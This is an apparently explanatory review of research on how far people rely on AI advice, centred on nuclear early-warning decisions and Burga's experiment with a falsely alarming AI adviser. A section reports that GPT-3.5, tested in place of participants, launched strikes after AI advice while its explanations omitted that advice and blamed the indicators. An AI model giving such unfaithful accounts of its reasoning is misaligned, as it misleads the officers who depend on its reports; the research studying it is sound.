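These choices can change the result. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a statistical model estimated the weight on a personal AI assistant's advice at 0.55. The standard formula, applied to the same kind of rounds after dropping those with small gaps and capping extreme scores, gave 0.41. A reader comparing two studies therefore needs to check that both calculated the weight in the same way.

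Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48 per cent when it suggested good quality. These are averages, and an average of 50 per cent could mean either that everyone moved halfway or that half the participants adopted the AI's number and the rest ignored it. In the second case, if the AI's warning were false, half the officers would have accepted it outright.

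The right weight to give advice depends on the adviser. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving advice about half the weight is generally rational if the adviser is well-intentioned and independent of the judge. An AI adviser in a warning centre would often read the same satellite data as the officer, so its estimate would add less than an independent one, and half the weight could be too much.

### Yes-or-no decisions

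For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, researchers measure reliance by counting how often people switch their answer after seeing the AI's advice. Agreement with the AI is a poorer measure because it includes cases in which the person already held the same view. But a switching rate doesn't show whether people were right to switch.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses two further measures for cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of times people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of times they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always settled on the right answer would score 1 on both.

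The researchers asked 46 people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two AI tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, which participants knew to be very rare in Europe. The researchers chose the cases so that each tool was right half the time. When participants were wrong and the tool was right, they took the balanced tool's advice 55 per cent of the time on average, and the dengue-heavy tool's 12 per cent. When participants were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer 58 per cent of the time with the balanced tool and 75 per cent with the dengue-heavy one. Participants seem to have noticed how often the dengue-heavy tool suggested dengue and discounted its advice even when it was right, which is a form of algorithm aversion.

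But as the rounds went on, participants using the same tool chose dengue more often even in their first answers, before they saw any advice. The judge-adviser design assumes that the AI has not influenced the first answer, which may stop being true in a long experiment.

A nuclear warning tool could easily have a similar skew. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that there are no real data on what reliably precedes a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Developers would have to train the software on invented examples, and attacks would almost certainly be far more common in them than in reality.

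The measured rate of automation bias also depends on which assessments researchers include in the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. They counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important 25 per cent threshold and the second followed incorrect AI advice to the wrong side. This happened in about 7 per cent of all assessments made with AI. Those assessments include some where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among those where this error was possible.

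### Times, searches, confidence and interviews

A switch shows that someone changed their mind but not how. Response times give a hint, because a person who accepts a warning in two seconds has probably not checked it. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, explanations led clinicians to think longer when they disagreed with the AI. But a quick answer may only mean that the case was easy.

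Records of what people looked up are a more direct measure of reliance. If a simulation lets an officer open the radar data behind a satellite alert, the software can log whether she did so before accepting the AI's assessment. *Check the box!*, a study of AI help in choosing job applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

Confidence ratings can detect the effect of advice that confirms what a person already thought, which the weight of advice misses. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore asked participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. Initial confidence also helps predict who will resist advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42 per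 cent. This resistance protects people from wrong AI advice only if the confident ones are usually right.

Many researchers also ask participants how much they trusted the system. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the answers do not necessarily show whether people relied on it appropriately. Interviews, like those after The Nuclear Biscuit, are better for finding out how participants understood the situation. But people make up reasons after the fact, so interviews work best alongside a record of what participants did.

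### Sensitivity and the threshold for seeing an attack

An AI adviser might help officers tell real attacks from harmless events, or it might only make them more willing to report an attack. Either could raise the number of real attacks they catch. Signal detection theory separates the two effects by using the hit rate (the share of real attacks that officers report) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events they report as attacks).

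The calculation first converts each share into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50 per cent has a z-score of zero, 80 per cent has one of 0.84, and 10 per cent has one of −1.28. Two formulas then give the person's sensitivity, d′, and criterion, c:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Higher sensitivity means that the person is better at telling attacks from harmless events. The criterion is the amount of evidence that they require before reporting an attack. It is zero if they lean neither way, positive if they are reluctant to report one, and negative if they are quick to do so. The following figures are invented:

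| Condition | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With AI | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |

With the AI, these officers are readier to judge that an event is an attack, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell attacks from other events, has barely changed. They catch more attacks and raise three times as many false alarms. Reporting only the hits would make the system look successful. Overall accuracy could also hide the change, because if half the events in the experiment were attacks, it would fall only from 85 per cent without the AI to 82.5 per cent with it.

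Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a milder version of this pattern. Their 290 online participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a language model that were right 70 per cent of the time. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with them, but did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy. Another group could explore the evidence with AI but received no recommendation, and its criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone.

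Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". People in their experiment started out very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a baseline criterion of 1.16, so lowering the threshold was not obviously harmful. Whether a threshold is too low depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies this principle to intelligence analysts, who should weigh the harm from false alerts against the harm from missed attacks when deciding whether to warn. By the same logic, an officer needs much less evidence to wake the president than the president needs to retaliate.

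*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same formulas to the advice itself. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. A negative criterion means the person tends to accept whatever the AI recommends, which helps if the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt if it isn't.

Both uses require many judgements. If each participant makes only one launch decision, researchers can calculate hit and false-alarm rates only for the whole group, and only if some participants face a real attack and others a false warning. They cannot estimate any one person's sensitivity or criterion.

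### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Calibrated reliance requires a standard for how much a warning is worth. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, supplies one. It combines the system's accuracy with the prior, which is the chance of an attack before the warning:

chance of attack after a warning = (prior × detection rate) / [prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate]

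Suppose that one in 100,000 suspicious events is an attack, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false warning for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Out of ten million events, 100 are attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. It also gives about 10,000 false warnings for the other 9,999,900 events. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 warnings are real, so a warning means about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

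People often misjudge how likely something is after seeing new evidence because they neglect the base rate, which is how common it is to begin with. In a medical example from von Felten and colleagues, 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clear 90 per cent of healthy women. Only about 7 per cent of the women who test positive have the disease, but even physicians tend to give a far higher figure.

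A crisis raises the prior probability of an attack. If it had risen to one in 100, the same warning from the same system would imply a chance of about 91 per cent. American procedures have roughly reflected this. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair wrote that the North American warning command in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the adversary's intentions (cited in the *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 2013 study of inadvertent nuclear war). Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a period of great tension, intelligence could supply one of those signs, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to complete the assessment.

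With the original prior of one in 100,000, a second warning from an independent system with the same accuracy would raise the chance of attack from about 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. Participants who treated an AI's reading of the first sensor's data as an independent second warning would be relying on the AI too much, however accurate its reading was.

Nobody knows the true prior probability of a nuclear attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that there may be too little evidence to estimate such probabilities precisely. Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling participants how common attacks are in the scenario and how often the system errs. Without this information, they can measure how much a warning changed participants' estimates, but not whether it changed them too much. Even the correct probability does not determine the right response, since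 a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack is a good reason to check again but not to retaliate.

### The comparisons an experiment needs

People sometimes change their answer simply because they get a second look. Some participants should therefore answer twice without advice, so that researchers don't attribute these changes to the AI. The pathology experiment had no such group, so some of the 7 per cent may have been ordinary inconsistency between estimates made two weeks apart.

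Another group should receive identical advice from a human. Otherwise researchers might conclude that people defer to machines when they would have deferred just as much to a human adviser. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the standard formula gave a human expert's advice a weight of 0.44, close to the personal AI's 0.41. The two advisers must also sound equally sure and seem to have the same track record, because differences in confidence or reputation may otherwise explain any difference in reliance.

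The AI also has to be right in some rounds and wrong in others. Otherwise, participants could appear to have good judgement simply by accepting all of its advice or rejecting all of it. The clearest example of the harm wrong advice can do is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

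*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a military experiment that combines all three comparisons, although participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI in hiring, describes two kinds of error that wrong advice can cause, using terms that psychologists first applied to aviation. An error of commission is following an incorrect instruction or announcement from the system, and an error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the system has not flagged it. A warning officer makes an error of commission by reporting an attack that the software has wrongly announced, and an error of omission by missing a real attack, or a broken sensor, because the screen shows no alert. An experiment with a false nuclear warning tests only for errors of commission. To test for errors of omission,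 researchers would need rounds in which the raw data point to a problem and the AI gives no alert.

### Design choices that change reliance

The order in which people see advice and evidence strongly affects how much the advice influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries of customer reviews along with the reviews themselves. The summaries influenced them most when they came first, and people who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion. This is a problem for the judge-adviser design, because asking for a first judgement may itself reduce the influence of the advice. Officers in a warning centre may see the software's assessment as soon as they see the alert, so these experiments could underestimate how much officers would rely on it. Researchers can check by showing some participants the advice from the start and comparing their final answers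 with those of a group that received no advice.

Designers can turn the same effect into a safeguard by requiring people to commit to a judgement before they see the advice. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which are designed to keep people from accepting advice too quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that in one-off decisions these methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed when 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Another method, making people consider why the AI might be wrong, reduced over-reliance in research described in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), but participants found the most effective versions frustrating. Officers with a few minutes to assess a launch might resent such a step even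 more, or rush through it.

Evidence on showing the AI's uncertainty is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying confidence levels helped people follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis list an experiment in which showing uncertainty had no effect, and in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. A confidence score can help only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Developers have no record of real nuclear attacks to test whether an AI's confidence in attack warnings tracks its accuracy. The score may still influence people, since participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language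 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) were more confident in their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty.

Explaining an AI's advice often does little to help people judge when to rely on it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, however, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. An officer could quickly check an explanation that pointed to a gap in one radar track, but could do little to check an inference about an adversary's intentions drawn from thousands of intelligence reports.

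A system could also leave out the recommendation, as one of Benk and Miller's did. Their participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with that version and 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation, which would be a serious delay if the same ratio held in a nuclear crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* suggests a change that would take no extra time. The Soviet system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to Petrov, which were interpretations of what its satellites had detected. Displaying "flash" would have reported the measurement and left the interpretation to him. The idea is plausible, but the paper supports it with an argument about Petrov's case, not an experiment.

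## An experiment with a false nuclear warning from an AI adviser

Only one experiment appears to have measured how often people choose a nuclear strike with and without an AI adviser. Tao Burga summarises his experiment in *AI-nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He gave participants a version of Petrov's problem, in which an AI warned of an attack but the raw data did not appear to show one.

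The study was Burga's undergraduate honours thesis at Brown University. *Tao Burga*, a profile by IAPS, the think tank where he later became a fellow, confirms this. The thesis dates from about 2024, judging by the papers it cites. Burga wrote that he might seek publication, but no journal version seems to have appeared. His thesis committee examined the work, a lighter check than peer review.

### The five scenarios

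Burga presented 113 people with five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators. An indicator might read "no abnormalities" or describe a sudden near-silence in communications, which could mean that North Korea was moving to secure channels before an attack. Participants estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, from 0 to 100 per cent, and decided whether to strike first. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator if they read them all.

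The first four crises were for practice and came in random order. After each one, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could compare their forecast with the outcome.

One group worked alone. Two others also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military and nuclear security material, and that drew only on the same 25 indicators. Burga had manipulated the assessments. One group's adviser, the "Robust AI", was roughly right in all four practice crises. The other group's adviser, the "Brittle AI", failed once, reporting a very high risk in a crisis where the indicators gave little cause for concern.

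In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the adviser for both AI groups put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Burga measured automation bias as the difference in launch rates between the Robust AI group and the group working alone.

Unlike Petrov, who had to judge whether missiles were already in the air, Burga's participants had to predict whether an adversary would launch, and they could start a nuclear war themselves. Their adviser was therefore more like a tool for forecasting an adversary's intentions than a satellite warning system.

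Burga's participants answered only once per crisis, after seeing the advice, instead of both before and after it as in the judge-adviser design. The AI's effect can therefore be measured only by comparing groups.

### Launch rates

| Group | Launches in the test crisis | Launch rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% | 3% to 23% |
| AI right in all four practice crises | 11 of 35 | 31.4% | 19% to 48% |
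| AI wrong in one practice crisis | 4 of 44 | 9.1% | 4% to 21% |

The counts can be worked out from the percentages in Burga's summary. They are the only group sizes that add up to 113 and round to his figures, and they also reproduce the p-value of .967 he reports for the difference between the first and third groups.

People with the reliable AI launched more than three times as often as people without one, a difference of 22.6 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the 95 per cent interval for that difference is wide, from about 5 to 41 points. At the low end, the AI would have led one person in twenty to launch, and at the high end two in five, either of which would be alarming in a real command centre.

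The evidence that the advice had any effect is moderate. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about .034, meaning that a gap at least this unlikely would arise about three times in a hundred if the advice made no difference. If one of the 11 people had decided not to launch, the p-value would have been about .06, above the conventional .05 threshold for statistical significance. Small studies with significant results also tend to exaggerate the size of an effect, because a smaller difference would not have been significant.

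The participants were not much like the people who would handle a nuclear warning. Their average age was 27, and 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Roughly ten people (9 per cent) were affiliated with the military and eight (7 per cent) knew about nuclear security. Spread over three groups, these were too few for Burga to have detected a difference between experts and novices. He also used only one test crisis, so the result may depend on how people reacted to its 25 indicators.

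### Was following the AI a bias?

Whether these participants showed automation bias depends on how much reliance on the AI was justified, and they had only four practice results from which to judge that.

Suppose that a participant initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely for the AI. After the AI has been right *s* times in *n* attempts, its expected accuracy is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. This is 5/6, or 83 per cent, after four successes in four attempts, and 4/6, or 67 per cent, after three in four. A participant with the Robust AI therefore had good reason to take its warning seriously, and more reason than one with the Brittle AI.

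By Bayes' rule, if an AI is right five times out of six, whether or not an attack is coming, its warning multiplies the odds of an attack by five. If it is right four times out of six, its warning only doubles them. If a participant reads the indicators and puts the chance of an attack at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3), the Robust AI's warning would raise it to about 63 per cent (5 to 3), and the Brittle AI's warning would raise it to 40 per cent (2 to 3).

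In Burga's data, people tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent. The imagined participant would therefore launch with the Robust AI and hold back with the Brittle AI, without any error of reasoning. This conclusion depends on how calm the indicators looked. If they had suggested a 10 per cent chance instead, even the Robust AI's warning would have raised it to only 36 per cent, and launching would have been much harder to defend.

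This calculation is generous to the participants because it treats the AI's warning as new evidence. The AI claimed to have used only the 25 indicators that participants could also see, so its warning was another reading of the same evidence. The four practice results also included both warnings and all-clears. If two of those crises had ended in an attack, the Robust AI would have given two correct warnings, and the same rule would put the reliability of its next warning at 3/4.

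However, most participants knew little about nuclear warning and had less than two minutes, so they could reasonably have thought that a specialised military model would interpret the indicators better than they could.

A study can settle such questions if the accuracy of its AI is known. An interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research of this kind on fact-checking. The researchers compared how people combined an AI's score with their own information and how a Bayesian would have done so. The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight, and sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. This was low-stakes civilian work, but the same comparison would suit a nuclear scenario in which participants knew how often the adviser erred.

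Someone who accepted the AI's 67 per cent estimate could still refuse to kill a great many people, since one such warning in three would be false. The launch rate therefore reflects both belief in the warning and willingness to strike first.

Participants' own estimates of the likelihood of an attack help to show whether the AI changed their beliefs or they merely obeyed it. The Robust AI group rated an attack as significantly more likely than the group without AI did, and across the human sample these estimates correctly predicted 89.2 per cent of launch decisions. The AI therefore seems to have changed what people believed. However, participants gave their estimate and their launch decision within the same minute or two, and some may have chosen an estimate to fit their decision.

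The AI groups also received the 67 per cent figure and a recommendation together, so Burga can't say whether the figure alone would have had the same effect, or whether the recommendation made striking first seem more acceptable.

The experiment did not compare the AI with a human adviser, a bigger gap that Burga acknowledges. If participants would have followed a human analyst with the same record just as readily, replacing the software with an analyst would not help.

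### Does seeing the AI fail protect people?

Burga concludes that experiencing a failure "effectively inoculated" participants against automation bias, and he recommends that anyone who operates such a system train on simulated failures. He calls the evidence tentative. The Brittle AI group launched at almost the same rate as the group without AI, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points lower to 13 points higher. An AI that had failed once might therefore still have persuaded a substantial minority to launch. There is stronger evidence that people launched less often with the Brittle AI than with the Robust AI, by about 22 points (95 per cent interval 5 to 40).

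Earlier research on industrial automation gives some reason to expect people to react strongly to a single failure. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a simulated process with an aid that identified faults. They varied how long participants worked with the aid before it failed, and whether the failure was the first or second. Failures affected trust and reliance more strongly than good experiences did. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found the same asymmetry in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). One bad assessment could therefore have outweighed three good ones for Burga's participants.

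The protection may not extend to other kinds of error, though. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulation with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen misses later relied less blindly on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission, but they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

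Burga's results are compatible with this. His Brittle AI raised a false alarm during practice and again in the test, so participants had already seen the error they faced. The experiment does not show whether they would have noticed if the AI had instead missed a real attack. Bahner and colleagues' study is also small, with only 24 participants, but it suggests that training would have to include each type of failure separately.

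There is also older evidence against the whole idea. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Given the experiments on failures, that conclusion seems too strong if it means that experience never changes anything. Failures may reduce the problem without removing it. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

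Even if a failure reduces false launches, it may do so for the wrong reason. Under the definition Raees and Papangelis use, appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Participants who had seen the Brittle AI fail may have learned to check its assessment against the indicators, or they may have stopped listening to it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people launch after 31 per cent of the AI's false warnings and 70 per cent of its real ones if they have never seen it fail. If seeing a failure helps people tell false warnings from real ones, the first figure might drop to 9 per cent while the second stays near 70. If it makes them distrust the AI in general, the second might drop to 30 as well. Burga's test crisis involved only a false warning, so his 9 per cent launch rate fits either explanation.

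General distrust is quite plausible. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often expect automation to be perfect and underestimate systems that make some errors. But it also cites work suggesting that an aid less than roughly 70 to 75 per cent reliable can make people perform worse than they would with no aid. The Brittle AI had been right in three of four practice crises (75 per cent), and Laplace's rule gives it an expected accuracy of 67 per cent, so ignoring it could be sensible.

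In a warning centre, the distinction would matter most when the AI advises against raising an alarm. Suppose a satellite reports five missiles and the AI correctly identifies a faulty sensor. An officer who has learned to check the AI's reasoning could use that information to stop a false alarm, while one who has learned only to distrust the AI might pass the alarm on. Kahn and colleagues found in their military experiment that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, so a training programme would need to test for both.

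It is also unclear how long the effect of a failure lasts. Burga's participants saw the false warning within minutes of the practice failure. A real officer might face one months after training, having seen the system work well in the meantime. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that automation bias should become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Burga's results suggest that this depends on how well the AI performs during that experience, since four good results seem to have made people more willing to follow it.

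### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of the participants

Burga also gave the survey to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model completed it ten times in each of the three conditions. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the test crisis, neither model launched in any of its ten runs without AI advice. With the Robust AI's advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Burga reports statistically significant automation bias in both models. He used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, because samples of ten violated the assumptions of standard tests. The change in GPT-3.5 is too large to attribute to chance, but a Fisher exact test of the change in GPT-4 gives a p-value of about .09. Ten runs of one model also differ from ten people, because they measure how much that model's answers vary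 under one set of instructions and settings. Burga did not try others.

Across all five crises, GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than the human participants. GPT-4 also launched more often, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after Burga corrected for three comparisons. Given the same indicators, the models rated an attack as more likely than people did in three of the five crises. GPT-3.5 also launched at a lower estimated probability of attack, with a cutoff of about 54 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for GPT-4 and the humans.

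GPT-3.5's explanations were often misleading. For five of its nine launches in the test crisis, the explanations omitted the AI adviser and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. Yet GPT-3.5 had never launched on those indicators without the advice. An officer who asked such a model to justify its recommendation could have received a plausible account of the data that left out the advice that changed the model's answer.

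Burga therefore recommends running several AI systems in parallel to assess a threat, without communication between them, and training them on different data so that they are less likely to fail in the same way. A system that reads another's output may adopt the other's error, and an officer would then see two systems that seemed to agree independently.

Later studies, such as *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), test newer models. *AI Arms and Influence* put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through 21 simulated nuclear crises, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. The models made the decisions in those crises, so the results do not show whether a person would follow an AI's false warning.

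### Replications and close variants

No replication of Burga's experiment with human participants seems to have appeared by October 2026. He offered to share his materials and suggested testing security experts, trying other scenarios and adding a control group advised by a human.

The nearest recent exercise is a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe how strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and others worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. They used a prototype digital twin, which is a computer model of a decision environment that people can run repeatedly under changed conditions. Every group played the same crisis three times:

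- first with ordinary intelligence updates, diplomatic options and group discussion
- then with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruptions as well
- finally with those disruptions and an AI tool that flagged points where bias might enter, but did not recommend any action

Every group played the rounds in this order, so any improvement in the third could have come from practice. Pogrebna and Paul sought insights from discussion and do not estimate how the AI changed the rate of nuclear use. No round repeated Burga's test, in which a trusted adviser wrongly recommends a strike.

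Some workshop participants said the AI gave them confidence, while others complained that they didn't know what it was optimising for. On the whole, they described accepting its output when it supported what they already thought and dismissing it when it did not. Burga's findings suggest a limit to this tendency, because his Robust AI contradicted the calm indicators and still raised people's estimates. But 24 of the 35 people in that group declined to launch, so many may have dismissed the warning in the way the workshop participants described.

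Two papers at a British international relations conference in June 2026 discussed AI advice in nuclear crises, but neither reported an experiment. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that AI advisers may push leaders towards aggression, based on psychological theory and reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine. *Foxes and Hedgehogs in Human-Machine Decision-Making at the Brink* (2026) offers a framework for analysing the effects of AI advisers on deterrence.

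Larger experiments have studied non-nuclear decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and compared human advisers with AI advisers, a comparison Burga's experiment lacked. It found that people's responses varied with task difficulty, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

"Black Box Warfare", a study of conventional targeting, points in the opposite direction from Burga's. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, it tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, and explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. Nearly a third of Burga's Robust AI group chose the strike, although a nuclear recommendation should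 meet even more resistance if the prospect of civilian deaths makes people warier of an AI's advice. The two studies differ in their participants, advisers and decisions, so it is unclear which difference matters.

A stronger version of Burga's experiment would add real warnings and a human adviser, and use far more people. If the true launch rates were 20 and 9 per cent, an effect half as large as Burga's, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

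## Whether officers, officials and the public respond alike

Most people in Burga's experiment had no military or nuclear expertise. If trained officers respond differently to an AI adviser, his results would be a poor guide to how people in a warning centre would behave. Nobody appears to have given officers and civilians the same nuclear scenario with the same AI advice. The available comparisons come from other tasks: identifying aircraft, approving strikes, rating new military technology and judging a Russian threat. Only the study of the Russian threat involves nuclear weapons, and it has no adviser.

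Advice can affect two groups equally even if they behave differently overall. Suppose an AI's warning raises the share of civilians who would launch from 20 to 30 per cent, and the share of officers from 5 to 15 per cent. Officers launch less often, but the warning adds ten percentage points in both groups, so a researcher interested only in its effect could test civilians instead. If the warning raised the officers' share only from 5 to 6 per cent, testing civilians would overstate its effect on officers.

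### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The closest comparison is a military but non-nuclear experiment by Kahn and colleagues. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022, all the respondents to a larger nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

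Participants saw pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

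| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
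| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. They made 20 such errors in 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), while the public made 143 in 1,592 (9.0 per cent). The count covers only the easier rounds, because participants could check those answers against the guide.

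The regression gives higher figures because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. If the AI was wrong in about half the rounds, the public made 143 errors in about 796 such rounds, or 18 per cent, and the cadets made 20 in about 258, or 8 per cent. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and accounts for each person playing several rounds. After these adjustments, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 per cent lower than the public's. Because there were so few errors, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly 19 to 81 per cent lower.

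Even the regression figures probably understate how easily people gave up a correct answer. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead a participant only if their first answer was right. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, members of the public abandoned a correct answer about 35 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and cadets about 11 per cent. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit and clearer pictures.

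The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to accept. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 counted as rejections make up nearly nine in ten of those rounds. But a cadet could reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer, and cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, and equally common in both groups. Neither conclusion is reliable until someone recounts only the rounds in which the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right.

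### Does training explain the gap?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped the cadets judge advice better, though they accept that their study cannot prove this. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. The cadets' answers to the attitude questions also suggest a more discriminating view of AI. They were more likely than the public to say that it has many beneficial uses, but also more likely to call it dangerous. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets slightly disagreed.

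The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the label made almost no difference to the public group. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, but it could not improve their accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers chose at random when the advice would be right, regardless of the label.

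A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent during practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. Some of the errors the researchers counted as automation bias may therefore have come from people reasonably relying on the advice because they knew they could not do the task.

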